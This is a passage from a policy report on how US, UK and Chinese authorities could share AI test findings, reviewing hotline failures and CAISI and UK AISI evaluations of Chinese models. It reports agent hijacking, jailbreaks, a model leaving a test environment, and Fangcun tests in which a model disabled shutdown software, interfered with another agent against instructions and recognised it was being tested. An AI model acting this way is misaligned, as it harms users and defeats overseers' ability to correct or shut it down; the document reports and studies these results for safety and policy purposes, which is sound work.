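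This pairing of CAISI with the CAC would help with laboratory findings more than the authors' definition of an incident does, because it would connect a body that tests models with a regulator that can order Chinese companies to correct their services. A report could go from CAISI to the CAC with only the two diplomatic services in between. The governments have so far put the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier in charge instead, and it is unclear whether CAISI or the CAC will have any role in the line.

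Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, support from the leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process". A foreign finding would then receive a polite acknowledgement but no test in China.

Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for warning each other. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but argue that waiting for it could take too long. This dispute matters less for laboratory findings. A government institute that has run a test already has the result, so it doesn't need a law that makes companies report, but it does need someone in China who can repeat the test.

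Elmgren later developed the idea with Sarah Godek. Their paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes regular talks in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents to each other and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups. A laboratory finding fits this version better because the routine sharing covers risks as well as incidents. A Chinese developer might have a representative in the subgroup that received the finding. That could speed up a repair, but it would also give the company an early chance to argue against the finding.

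Both proposals depend on each government believing it benefits. Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, and think the best protection is for both governments to perceive roughly equal risk. Laboratory findings could upset that balance if American testers sent many reports about Chinese open-weight models and received few about American ones. Chinese officials might then see the arrangement as a way for Americans to complain, and the Geneva talks suggest they would respond by bringing up chips.

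### Earlier crisis lines

China and the United States have had direct lines before, and Elmgren and Koh list four occasions on which these failed.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | Collision of US and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
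| 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House | China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant and cancelled related military talks |
| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant |

In each case a line existed and the Chinese side chose not to use it, so a new line for AI could fail in the same way. The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, also requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

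The main proposed remedy is to put the new channel in civilian agencies, because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first. That would probably help a little, but the Beijing-Washington hotline failed in 1999 and 2001 even though it connected the two governments' leaders rather than their militaries. Regular use may work better, because an official who has spoken to a counterpart every month has less reason to treat a call as a political event.

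Godek and Elmgren point to a more encouraging precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value. The agreement has survived since 1998, but its meetings were among those China cancelled after Pelosi's visit, and they stopped for well over a year before resuming in 2024.

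The record is more worrying for emergencies than for laboratory findings. All four failures happened during public confrontations, when answering the phone might have looked weak. A test result usually arrives on an ordinary day and doesn't need an answer within the hour. A 48-hour delay would make a line useless against a spreading cyberattack but would hardly matter for a model whose release is a month away. The risk is that a finding arrives during a dispute and the recipients set it aside, leaving the senders unable to tell whether anyone has read it.

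Drug enforcement in the same year shows that specific American information can lead to Chinese action. According to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), China used information from US law enforcement to arrest 21 of its citizens in August 2026 for making and distributing chemicals for illegal drugs. The Chinese list describes close joint work, several solved cases and dozens of suspects in the two countries, but doesn't mention an American tip-off.

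This case is closer to what a foreign tester wants than any of the crisis calls. One government passed on evidence, the other could check it, and the police acted. The comparison has limits, because the Chinese police presumably had a criminal law to enforce, while a dangerous AI model may break no Chinese law. The suspects were also not leading technology companies. The two countries' police have been in contact over drugs for years, and drug control is part of the trade bargaining between the two presidents.

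Politics could still interrupt the AI talks. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the chip rules of 16 November. In a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results of September may be close to the limit of what the relationship can bear. Triolo was more hopeful and thought an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but said its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. That condition is hard to meet when sharing test results, because the recipient needs the sensitive details to repeat the test.

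### The UK-China dialogue

The US-China line does not include the British government, whose institute UK AISI tested Kimi K3. To use the line, the institute would have to give its result to an American agency and ask it to call Beijing. Chinese officials would then receive the finding as an American message, tied to the export dispute between the two countries.

Britain has an alternative in its AI dialogue with China, which met in May 2025 and May 2026. The CAC attended at least the first meeting. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department and coordinates its work on AI, co-chaired the dialogue for China, according to Elmgren and Koh. A British official could therefore describe a test result to the diplomat in charge of AI and, if the CAC attended, to the regulator that supervises the developer.

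This arrangement has some advantages for UK AISI's findings. The institute is part of a government department, so its results can go into an official brief without passing through another country. British officials also risk less if the conversation turns to export controls, because the United States sets most of the chip restrictions that China resents. Britain has no developer competing with Moonshot or DeepSeek on the scale of the American laboratories, so a British finding is harder to dismiss as an attempt to help a domestic competitor. Chinese officials might still see Britain primarily as an American ally.

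The main weakness is the timetable, as the two known meetings were a year apart. If UK AISI completed a test in June and waited for the next dialogue, the developer could have released several new models before Chinese officials heard the result. British diplomats in Beijing could deliver an urgent finding between meetings, perhaps to Sun's department, and use the dialogue to ask what had happened to it. The foreign ministry would still have to persuade the CAC, over which it has no authority.

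British testers could also offer China something in return by proposing that both sides run the same test on the same published model and compare results at the next meeting. They could propose this because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used UK AISI's Inspect software. A joint test would suit a known weakness in an open-weight model better than a sudden danger. The laboratory or a similar Chinese institute would have to take part, because diplomats cannot rerun a test.

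## Foreign government tests of Chinese models and what followed them

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published at least five evaluations of Chinese AI models, one jointly with UK AISI. Anyone in China, including the developers and the regulator, could read the results. In their announcements, the testers do not mention telling a developer or a Chinese authority beforehand, so these count as publication rather than delivery through a route. Two of the developers later took steps to limit cyber misuse of their models, but no evidence connects those steps to the tests.

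The evaluations mix findings about dangers with results on performance, price and politics. A Chinese official responsible for safety would have little use for anything except the findings about dangers, which make up a small part of most of the evaluations.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, announced the first evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some private.

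Two results were clear danger findings. The first concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The second concerned jailbreaking, the use of specially worded prompts to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

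The remaining results concerned other matters:

- **Performance:** the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost:** one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance.
- **Political content:** the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.
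- **Adoption:** downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

CAISI ran the published weights on local machines instead of using DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its chatbot. Anyone who wanted the internet regulator, the CAC, to act on the results would first have to repeat the tests on the chatbot. CAISI acknowledged that its cost comparison also had limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

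The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His language fit CAISI's instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and the centre's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems" and malign foreign influence.

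American politicians took up the report quickly. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and the consultant Divyansh Kaushik called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids". Both wanted Americans to stop using DeepSeek, and neither asked the company to fix anything. The announcement contains no request to the company either.

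### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

The next two evaluations contain almost no findings about dangers. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. It ran eight benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and three DeepSeek models.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, above DeepSeek V3.1 (36.7%) but below GPT-5 (65.6%). On Cybench, the other cyber benchmark, it matched V3.1 at 40%. These scores show some ability to do hacking tasks, but CAISI reported no test of whether the model would refuse a malicious request.

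CAISI also measured how often the model agreed with Communist Party talking points, which was about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It warned that these scores were not comparable with those from the September evaluation because it had added questions since then. An American reader would probably see the 26% figure as a defect, but a Chinese official might see it as a sign of compliance, because China's filing standard penalises answers that violate "socialist core values".

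CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The comparison models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, and there were nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best US models. It reached this figure with a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

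pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and the American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were more than 12 times V4's.

This method ranks models but doesn't define a threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. A model eight months behind the leader might still be able to cause serious harm if the leader had that ability a year ago. The closest result to a finding of danger came from a set of difficult hacking challenges, of which V4 solved 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI estimated V4's figure from a subset of the tests.

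The testers took some precautions that a developer might appreciate. They chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, and they reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed on a level with US models only about two months old, so the company has a public basis for disputing the ranking, though that dispute would be about competitiveness rather than safety.

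This evaluation included no results for jailbreaking or hijacking, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses CAISI reported in September 2025.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI tested safeguards again when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, has the most detailed safety tests of the five. It compares the model with closed US models and with other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

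GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known software flaw and works over many steps to write code that exploits it. Its safeguards seem to respond more to malicious wording, which an attacker can leave out, than to the work itself.

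In biology, the model answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows that the model's refusals are weak, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

The assessment also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and that the model withstood CAISI's automated search for new attacks better than the other open-weight models did.

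CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who downloaded the weights would. It cautioned that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards. It treated its results as a lower bound on misuse, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro separately because it thought they might be the most capable open-weight models at cyber tasks. It used short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

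### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It is the only one of the five evaluations published before the weights were available.

The institutes ran ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks involve flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. They also ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

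| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | None reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

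The institutes concluded from the one completed attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in ten runs from below 1% to about 45%.

The simulated network was also easier than most real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a way through. TechInformed adds that later steps require more actions and more specialist knowledge. An average of 17 out of 32 steps therefore doesn't mean that Kimi K3 did half the work.

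Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. This matters more than its low ranking might suggest, because an attacker might get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. The institutes had switched off the US models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2 gives that model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, three percentage points lower than in the joint assessment, probably because the testers used different settings. A Chinese laboratory would need to know those settings to repeat the work.

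The weights were not yet public, so the testers probably accessed Kimi K3 through a hosted service. If Moonshot offers the same service in mainland China, the safeguards failed in a service that the CAC can regulate directly. The assessment does not identify the service or state whether Moonshot knew about the tests.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast, four days after the assessment. A newsletter, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, said the licence was restrictive. The restrictions TechInformed describes are commercial: some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain sizes must carry its branding. Neither condition would hinder a hacker, and there is no evidence that Moonshot wrote the licence in response to the assessment.

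According to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the private American company Frontier Security reported in August that Kimi K3 had left a test environment, and Moonshot did not immediately comment.

### Notice, wording and replies

The table gives what the published record shows about each evaluation.

| Evaluation | Notice to the developer or a Chinese authority | Main message | Chinese reply | Later change |
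|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | None mentioned | US models are better and "adversary AI" is risky | None found | None established |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | None mentioned | China's best model, but behind US ones | None found | None established |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None mentioned | About eight months behind | None found | None established |
| GLM-5.2 | None mentioned | Probably the best open-weight model, with mixed safeguards | None found | Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights |
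| Kimi K3 | None mentioned | Well behind US models, but safeguards did not block attacks | None found | Moonshot reduced the cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The missing notices are unsurprising. CAISI could download and run DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models itself, so it did not need the companies' cooperation. It may also have written to them privately. Researchers often warn developers of ordinary software before publishing a flaw, because attackers could use the details. Most of these reports gave overall scores and left out working attacks, so the testers had less reason to give advance warning.

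The entries for replies are weaker evidence. The Decoder and TechInformed both describe the Kimi K3 assessment in detail, but neither quotes Moonshot or a Chinese official. For the other evaluations, the sources are mainly the testers' own documents and early American press reports, which would not include a later reply. A company could also have replied in the Chinese press or in a private letter.

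A lack of reply would not show that a developer had rejected the finding. DeepSeek acted on Wiz's private report about its exposed database, apparently without replying. The evaluations were addressed to American readers and contained no requests to the developers, so a developer might not reply simply because it saw no reason to.

The wording became more technical after September 2025 but still emphasized competition with the United States. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 begins with how far the model trails the best US models and lists the safeguard failure last among its findings. UK AISI also began with this gap when it introduced the work on its website.

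Shen's (2026) article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. A Chinese official who read only the opening could reasonably conclude that the Americans had found Kimi K3 fairly harmless.

Politics made Moonshot less likely to respond cooperatively. Around the same time, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. If Moonshot had replied to the assessment, it would probably have had to answer those accusations too, so its lawyers might well have preferred that it say nothing.

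### Did the tests change Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot's next model is the best candidate for a change prompted by a foreign assessment. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, three months after the assessment. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

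K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The two institutes had tested similar skills. Moonshot chose a remedy that still works after people download the model. Users can remove refusals from published weights, but they would have to train the model further to teach it skills it never learned.

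The reduction was limited, however, and K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than the predecessor the institutes had examined. By Moonshot's own measure, then, the new model was more capable at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, believes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training. If he is right, K3.1 Pro may have kept much of the base's cyber knowledge. The Indian Express reported that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures, and Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

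Other explanations for the change are at least as plausible as the foreign assessment. China's ministries had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools eight days before the announcement. That was probably too late to prompt new training, but Moonshot may have known what the government was planning. Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, although none of the five evaluations assessed a Tencent model. Something other than foreign tests must therefore have influenced Tencent, and it could have influenced Moonshot too. The Indian Express report does not connect K3.1 Pro with the British and American assessment.

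The evidence on Z.ai is weaker still. Its security reviews before the release of GLM-5.3 could plausibly have been a response to CAISI's results on GLM-5.2, but the commerce ministry's meetings in July had also given the company a reason to be careful.

### What public cases can show about private delivery

The five evaluations cover models from three companies and all involve the same American testing body, so they are too few to show how Chinese recipients would treat a private warning. None is a documented case of private delivery, so the public cases cannot be compared with private ones. If Moonshot had received the Kimi K3 result privately and then made the same changes, outsiders would have seen almost the same sequence of events.

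The published cases may also be unrepresentative. A developer that fixed its model after a private warning might never mention it, and the testers might then see no need to publish. The public record would then leave out successful warnings and make the results look worse than they are. This effect is probably smaller for CAISI, because it is instructed to publish evaluations of Chinese models whether or not the developers cooperate.

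A private report could add test material that is not public. ExploitBench is public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat that part of the work without help. CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests and its hijacking test are private, but a confidential report could include some of the prompts and leave out the comparison with American models. The "adversary AI" language would still be on the public record, and the recipient would probably have read it already.

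A private report would have given Moonshot time to postpone publishing Kimi K3's weights, but probably not to retrain the model. The institutes tested it within a week of its launch, which left Moonshot four days before it was due to publish the weights. Even if they had reported a successful attack on the first day, Moonshot would have had at most eleven days, counting from the launch. To allow time for retraining, the institutes would have needed access before the launch, which only Moonshot could have given them.

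## How credible Chinese authorities would find a foreign result

An official in Beijing who receives a foreign finding that a Chinese model is dangerous has to judge whether the measurement is right and why the sender shared it. The official might accept that the model wrote working attack code in a third of the tests and still suspect that the sender wants to hurt its sales. A Chinese laboratory can repeat the test to check the measurement, but not the motive. Chinese officials and state media have written mostly about motive.

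### Chinese statements about motive

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said the United States must prove that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before substantive AI talks can take place. Officials often use the account to signal policy thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post also called for all participants to jointly draw a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

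The demand for a jointly drawn line matters more for foreign findings. A tester who reports that a Chinese model is dangerous has decided alone that it is a security matter. By the post's reasoning, a Chinese official could accept the test score and still reject a foreigner's right to decide what it means. The writer also complained that Washington wanted to make its own "safety boundaries" the world's default rules.

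The post was not a government statement, and Beijing does not seem to have insisted on the condition. The two governments held talks in New York three weeks later, and their published wording on AI does not mention proof about American companies. The condition was therefore probably a bargaining position. Still, an official who wants to reject a foreign warning can use the post as a politically safe argument.

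The dispute over copying brought similar arguments from ministries. On 8 September, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to an NSA notice. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (units of text) from American models since at least late 2024 (MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

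The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and said American companies also distil Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson objected that US security agencies had tied individual companies' interests to national security. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but was still willing to talk on equal terms. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears".

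The advisory concerned copying, not dangerous behaviour, but three of the companies it named, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, made all the models in CAISI's five published evaluations. An official who had just rejected one set of American charges against these companies would probably see a CAISI finding as another such charge, though no official has said so.

Some Chinese engineers are just as suspicious. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read September post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI available to everyone, and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Commenters dismissed risk warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as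 alarmism.

Zhang thinks Chinese technologists, who have the closest contact with their American counterparts, are starting to see anti-Chinese ideology as the Americans' only motive. She finds a different kind of distrust among political analysts in Beijing. They explain American behaviour by company balance sheets and opinion polls, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. If she is right, these analysts could mistake an honest warning about extreme risk for a sales tactic.

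Zhang's evidence is a viral post, the reactions to it and her own conversations, so it cannot show how common these views are. No published survey appears to have asked Chinese officials or AI experts how they would judge a foreign test result. There are also signs of close attention to foreign work. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads the American safety debate every day and writes a report on it.

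A recipient could also set a warning aside without suspecting anyone. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered cases like the American agents' escapes. An official who agreed with him might consider the finding correct but premature.

### A Tsinghua view of the agenda

Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, holds Beijing partly responsible. The Chinese government has consistently asked for technical engagement instead of politicised discussion, but as of early September it had not publicly set out its own agenda or aims for the AI dialogue. The United States has therefore shaped many of the proposed agenda items. A foreign finding that a Chinese model is dangerous would probably look like one more American item, even if it concerned a risk that Chinese regulators had named themselves.

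Xiao argues that political obstacles matter more than technical ones, and recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also proposes a joint working group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. Xiao lists "unexpected frontier model behavior" and "AI vulnerability notification" among the subjects for a communication mechanism. Both would cover some laboratory findings that would probably be excluded from the incident channel the US Treasury secretary described.

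Shared vocabulary is another concern. It was one of the topics in a May podcast that Xiao hosted with scholars from Tongji and Fudan universities and a researcher from Alibaba, according to the programme notes for CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). Agreed terms would also make findings clearer, since a Chinese reader of a report that uses the ambiguous word *anquan* may not know which kind of problem the tester has found.

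### American reasons for distrust

The American complaints are more specific than the commerce ministry's answer suggests. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. The ministry replied that distillation is common and that some American terms of use are unfair, but neither point explains why anyone would need fraudulent accounts.

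However, the companies making these accusations compete with the ones they accuse. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Lizzi Lee called the accusations "still contested allegations". She also noted that the agencies had alleged unauthorised access to restricted capabilities, which goes beyond ordinary distillation.

The White House has added a safety argument. In an April memorandum, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). The concern is reasonable because a copied model might gain the original's abilities without its refusals. But the memorandum puts this safety claim inside a complaint about competition, the mixture Yuyuantantian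 objected to.

Chinese models' weak safeguards give foreigners another reason for doubt. Researchers at the China Media Project used a simple, years-old jailbreak to get instructions for fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. They also found that DeepSeek's own technical papers put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models. DeepSeek said a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but the researchers had tested its website, where that system was presumably running.

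DeepSeek's own figure would be useful to a foreign tester. A Chinese official can dismiss an American claim about weak refusals as propaganda, but would find it harder to dismiss the same claim from DeepSeek.

Chinese findings about American models face similar doubts. Xiao says the China National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. An American official would probably ask whether China had found a real flaw or wanted to discourage the use of a rival product. Xiao sees the case as part of a cycle of reciprocal actions that could undermine the dialogue.

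### What a Chinese laboratory needs to repeat a test

A recipient who distrusts the sender can still check the result if a laboratory in China can run the same test on the same model. Chinese officials' own estimates of Chinese models may also be close to foreign ones. CAC officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind its leading US rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, which carried a Reuters review. UK AISI's estimate for open models in general is similar.

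A result is easiest to check when the model's weights are published, because the laboratory can download the files the tester used and confirm they are identical by comparing hashes (short codes calculated from the files' contents). The laboratory can also repeat the test through a public programming interface, but the company could change the model or its filters between the two tests. The laboratory can check a result from an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

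The tester also has to give the exact model version and test settings. The settings include the instructions that frame the task, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the limit on how long it may work, and the sampling temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Different settings probably explain the gap between the two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2.

The laboratory then needs the test material and the scoring rules. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, CAISI's tests of DeepSeek used public jailbreak prompts, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat much of that work without asking CAISI for anything. A score from a private question set is less informative to the recipient, because only the tester can check whether the questions were fair.

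Finally, both sides need enough runs. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack with probability *p* on each attempt, and a laboratory makes *n* independent attempts. The chance that it sees no success at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a Chinese laboratory that also made ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The laboratory might then report in good faith that the foreign result was wrong. It would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on the number of attempts and what would count as a failure to confirm the result.

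Comparisons with American models are much harder to check. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services, and the September advisory recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. A Chinese laboratory that tried to repeat the American half of a CAISI comparison might get no answers or deliberately degraded ones. It also could not switch off the American models' filters, which the two institutes did when they tested Kimi K3.

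A finding that a model is dangerous does not need the comparison with American models, because whether a model can attack a network does not depend on how well GPT-5.5 does the same task. Leaving out the comparison would remove the numbers that are hardest to check and those that look most like competition. It would also avoid sending China transcripts of American models' work, which a developer could use for distillation.

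### The danger of publishing the details

The details that make a result easiest to check can also help an attacker. A working exploit may succeed against unpatched software, a successful jailbreak may work on other models, and detailed biology questions with marked answers could teach someone what to look for. If the model's weights are public, its developer cannot withdraw it once the details are published. Publication can also spoil the test, because later models may be trained on the answers.

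How much a tester can safely share depends on the subject. A test of whether a model lets a user shut it down contains little that a criminal could use, so a tester could publish all of it. But a tester who checks whether a model helps with biological weapons may have to withhold the prompts, the answers and the marking scheme. The most serious findings are therefore likely to be the hardest to confirm, and an official who already doubts the sender may treat the missing evidence as another reason for doubt.

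Sharing in stages would reduce this problem. The tester could publish the method, the settings and the overall scores, and give the sensitive material to one named Chinese laboratory. Alternatively, the laboratory could write its own questions on the same subject, which would show whether the danger was real, though it would not reproduce the exact score. The tester could also publish a hash of the withheld material so that later recipients could confirm it had not changed. These steps would not remove the risk that material sent to a Chinese laboratory reaches an intelligence service.

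### Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek

Chinese groups have begun to publish results that resemble foreign ones. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The evaluations, which Reuters described in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (The Straits Times), examined whether an AI agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

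The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But after being warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

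The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model usually obeys a clear instruction and that the danger arises when the instruction is missing. A developer could reduce the problem with better default instructions, which would cost much less than retraining, but a user who runs the weights privately could omit those instructions.

Fangcun said the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. It may have behaved better than it would in normal use, or it may have treated the shutdown as part of a game. MEXC, relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, describes similar results from Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that measured how often Chinese models recognised a test. Kimi K2.6 did so 60% of the time, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning. A Chinese laboratory whose version of a foreign test was more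 realistic than the original, or less realistic, could therefore get a different result without either side making a mistake.

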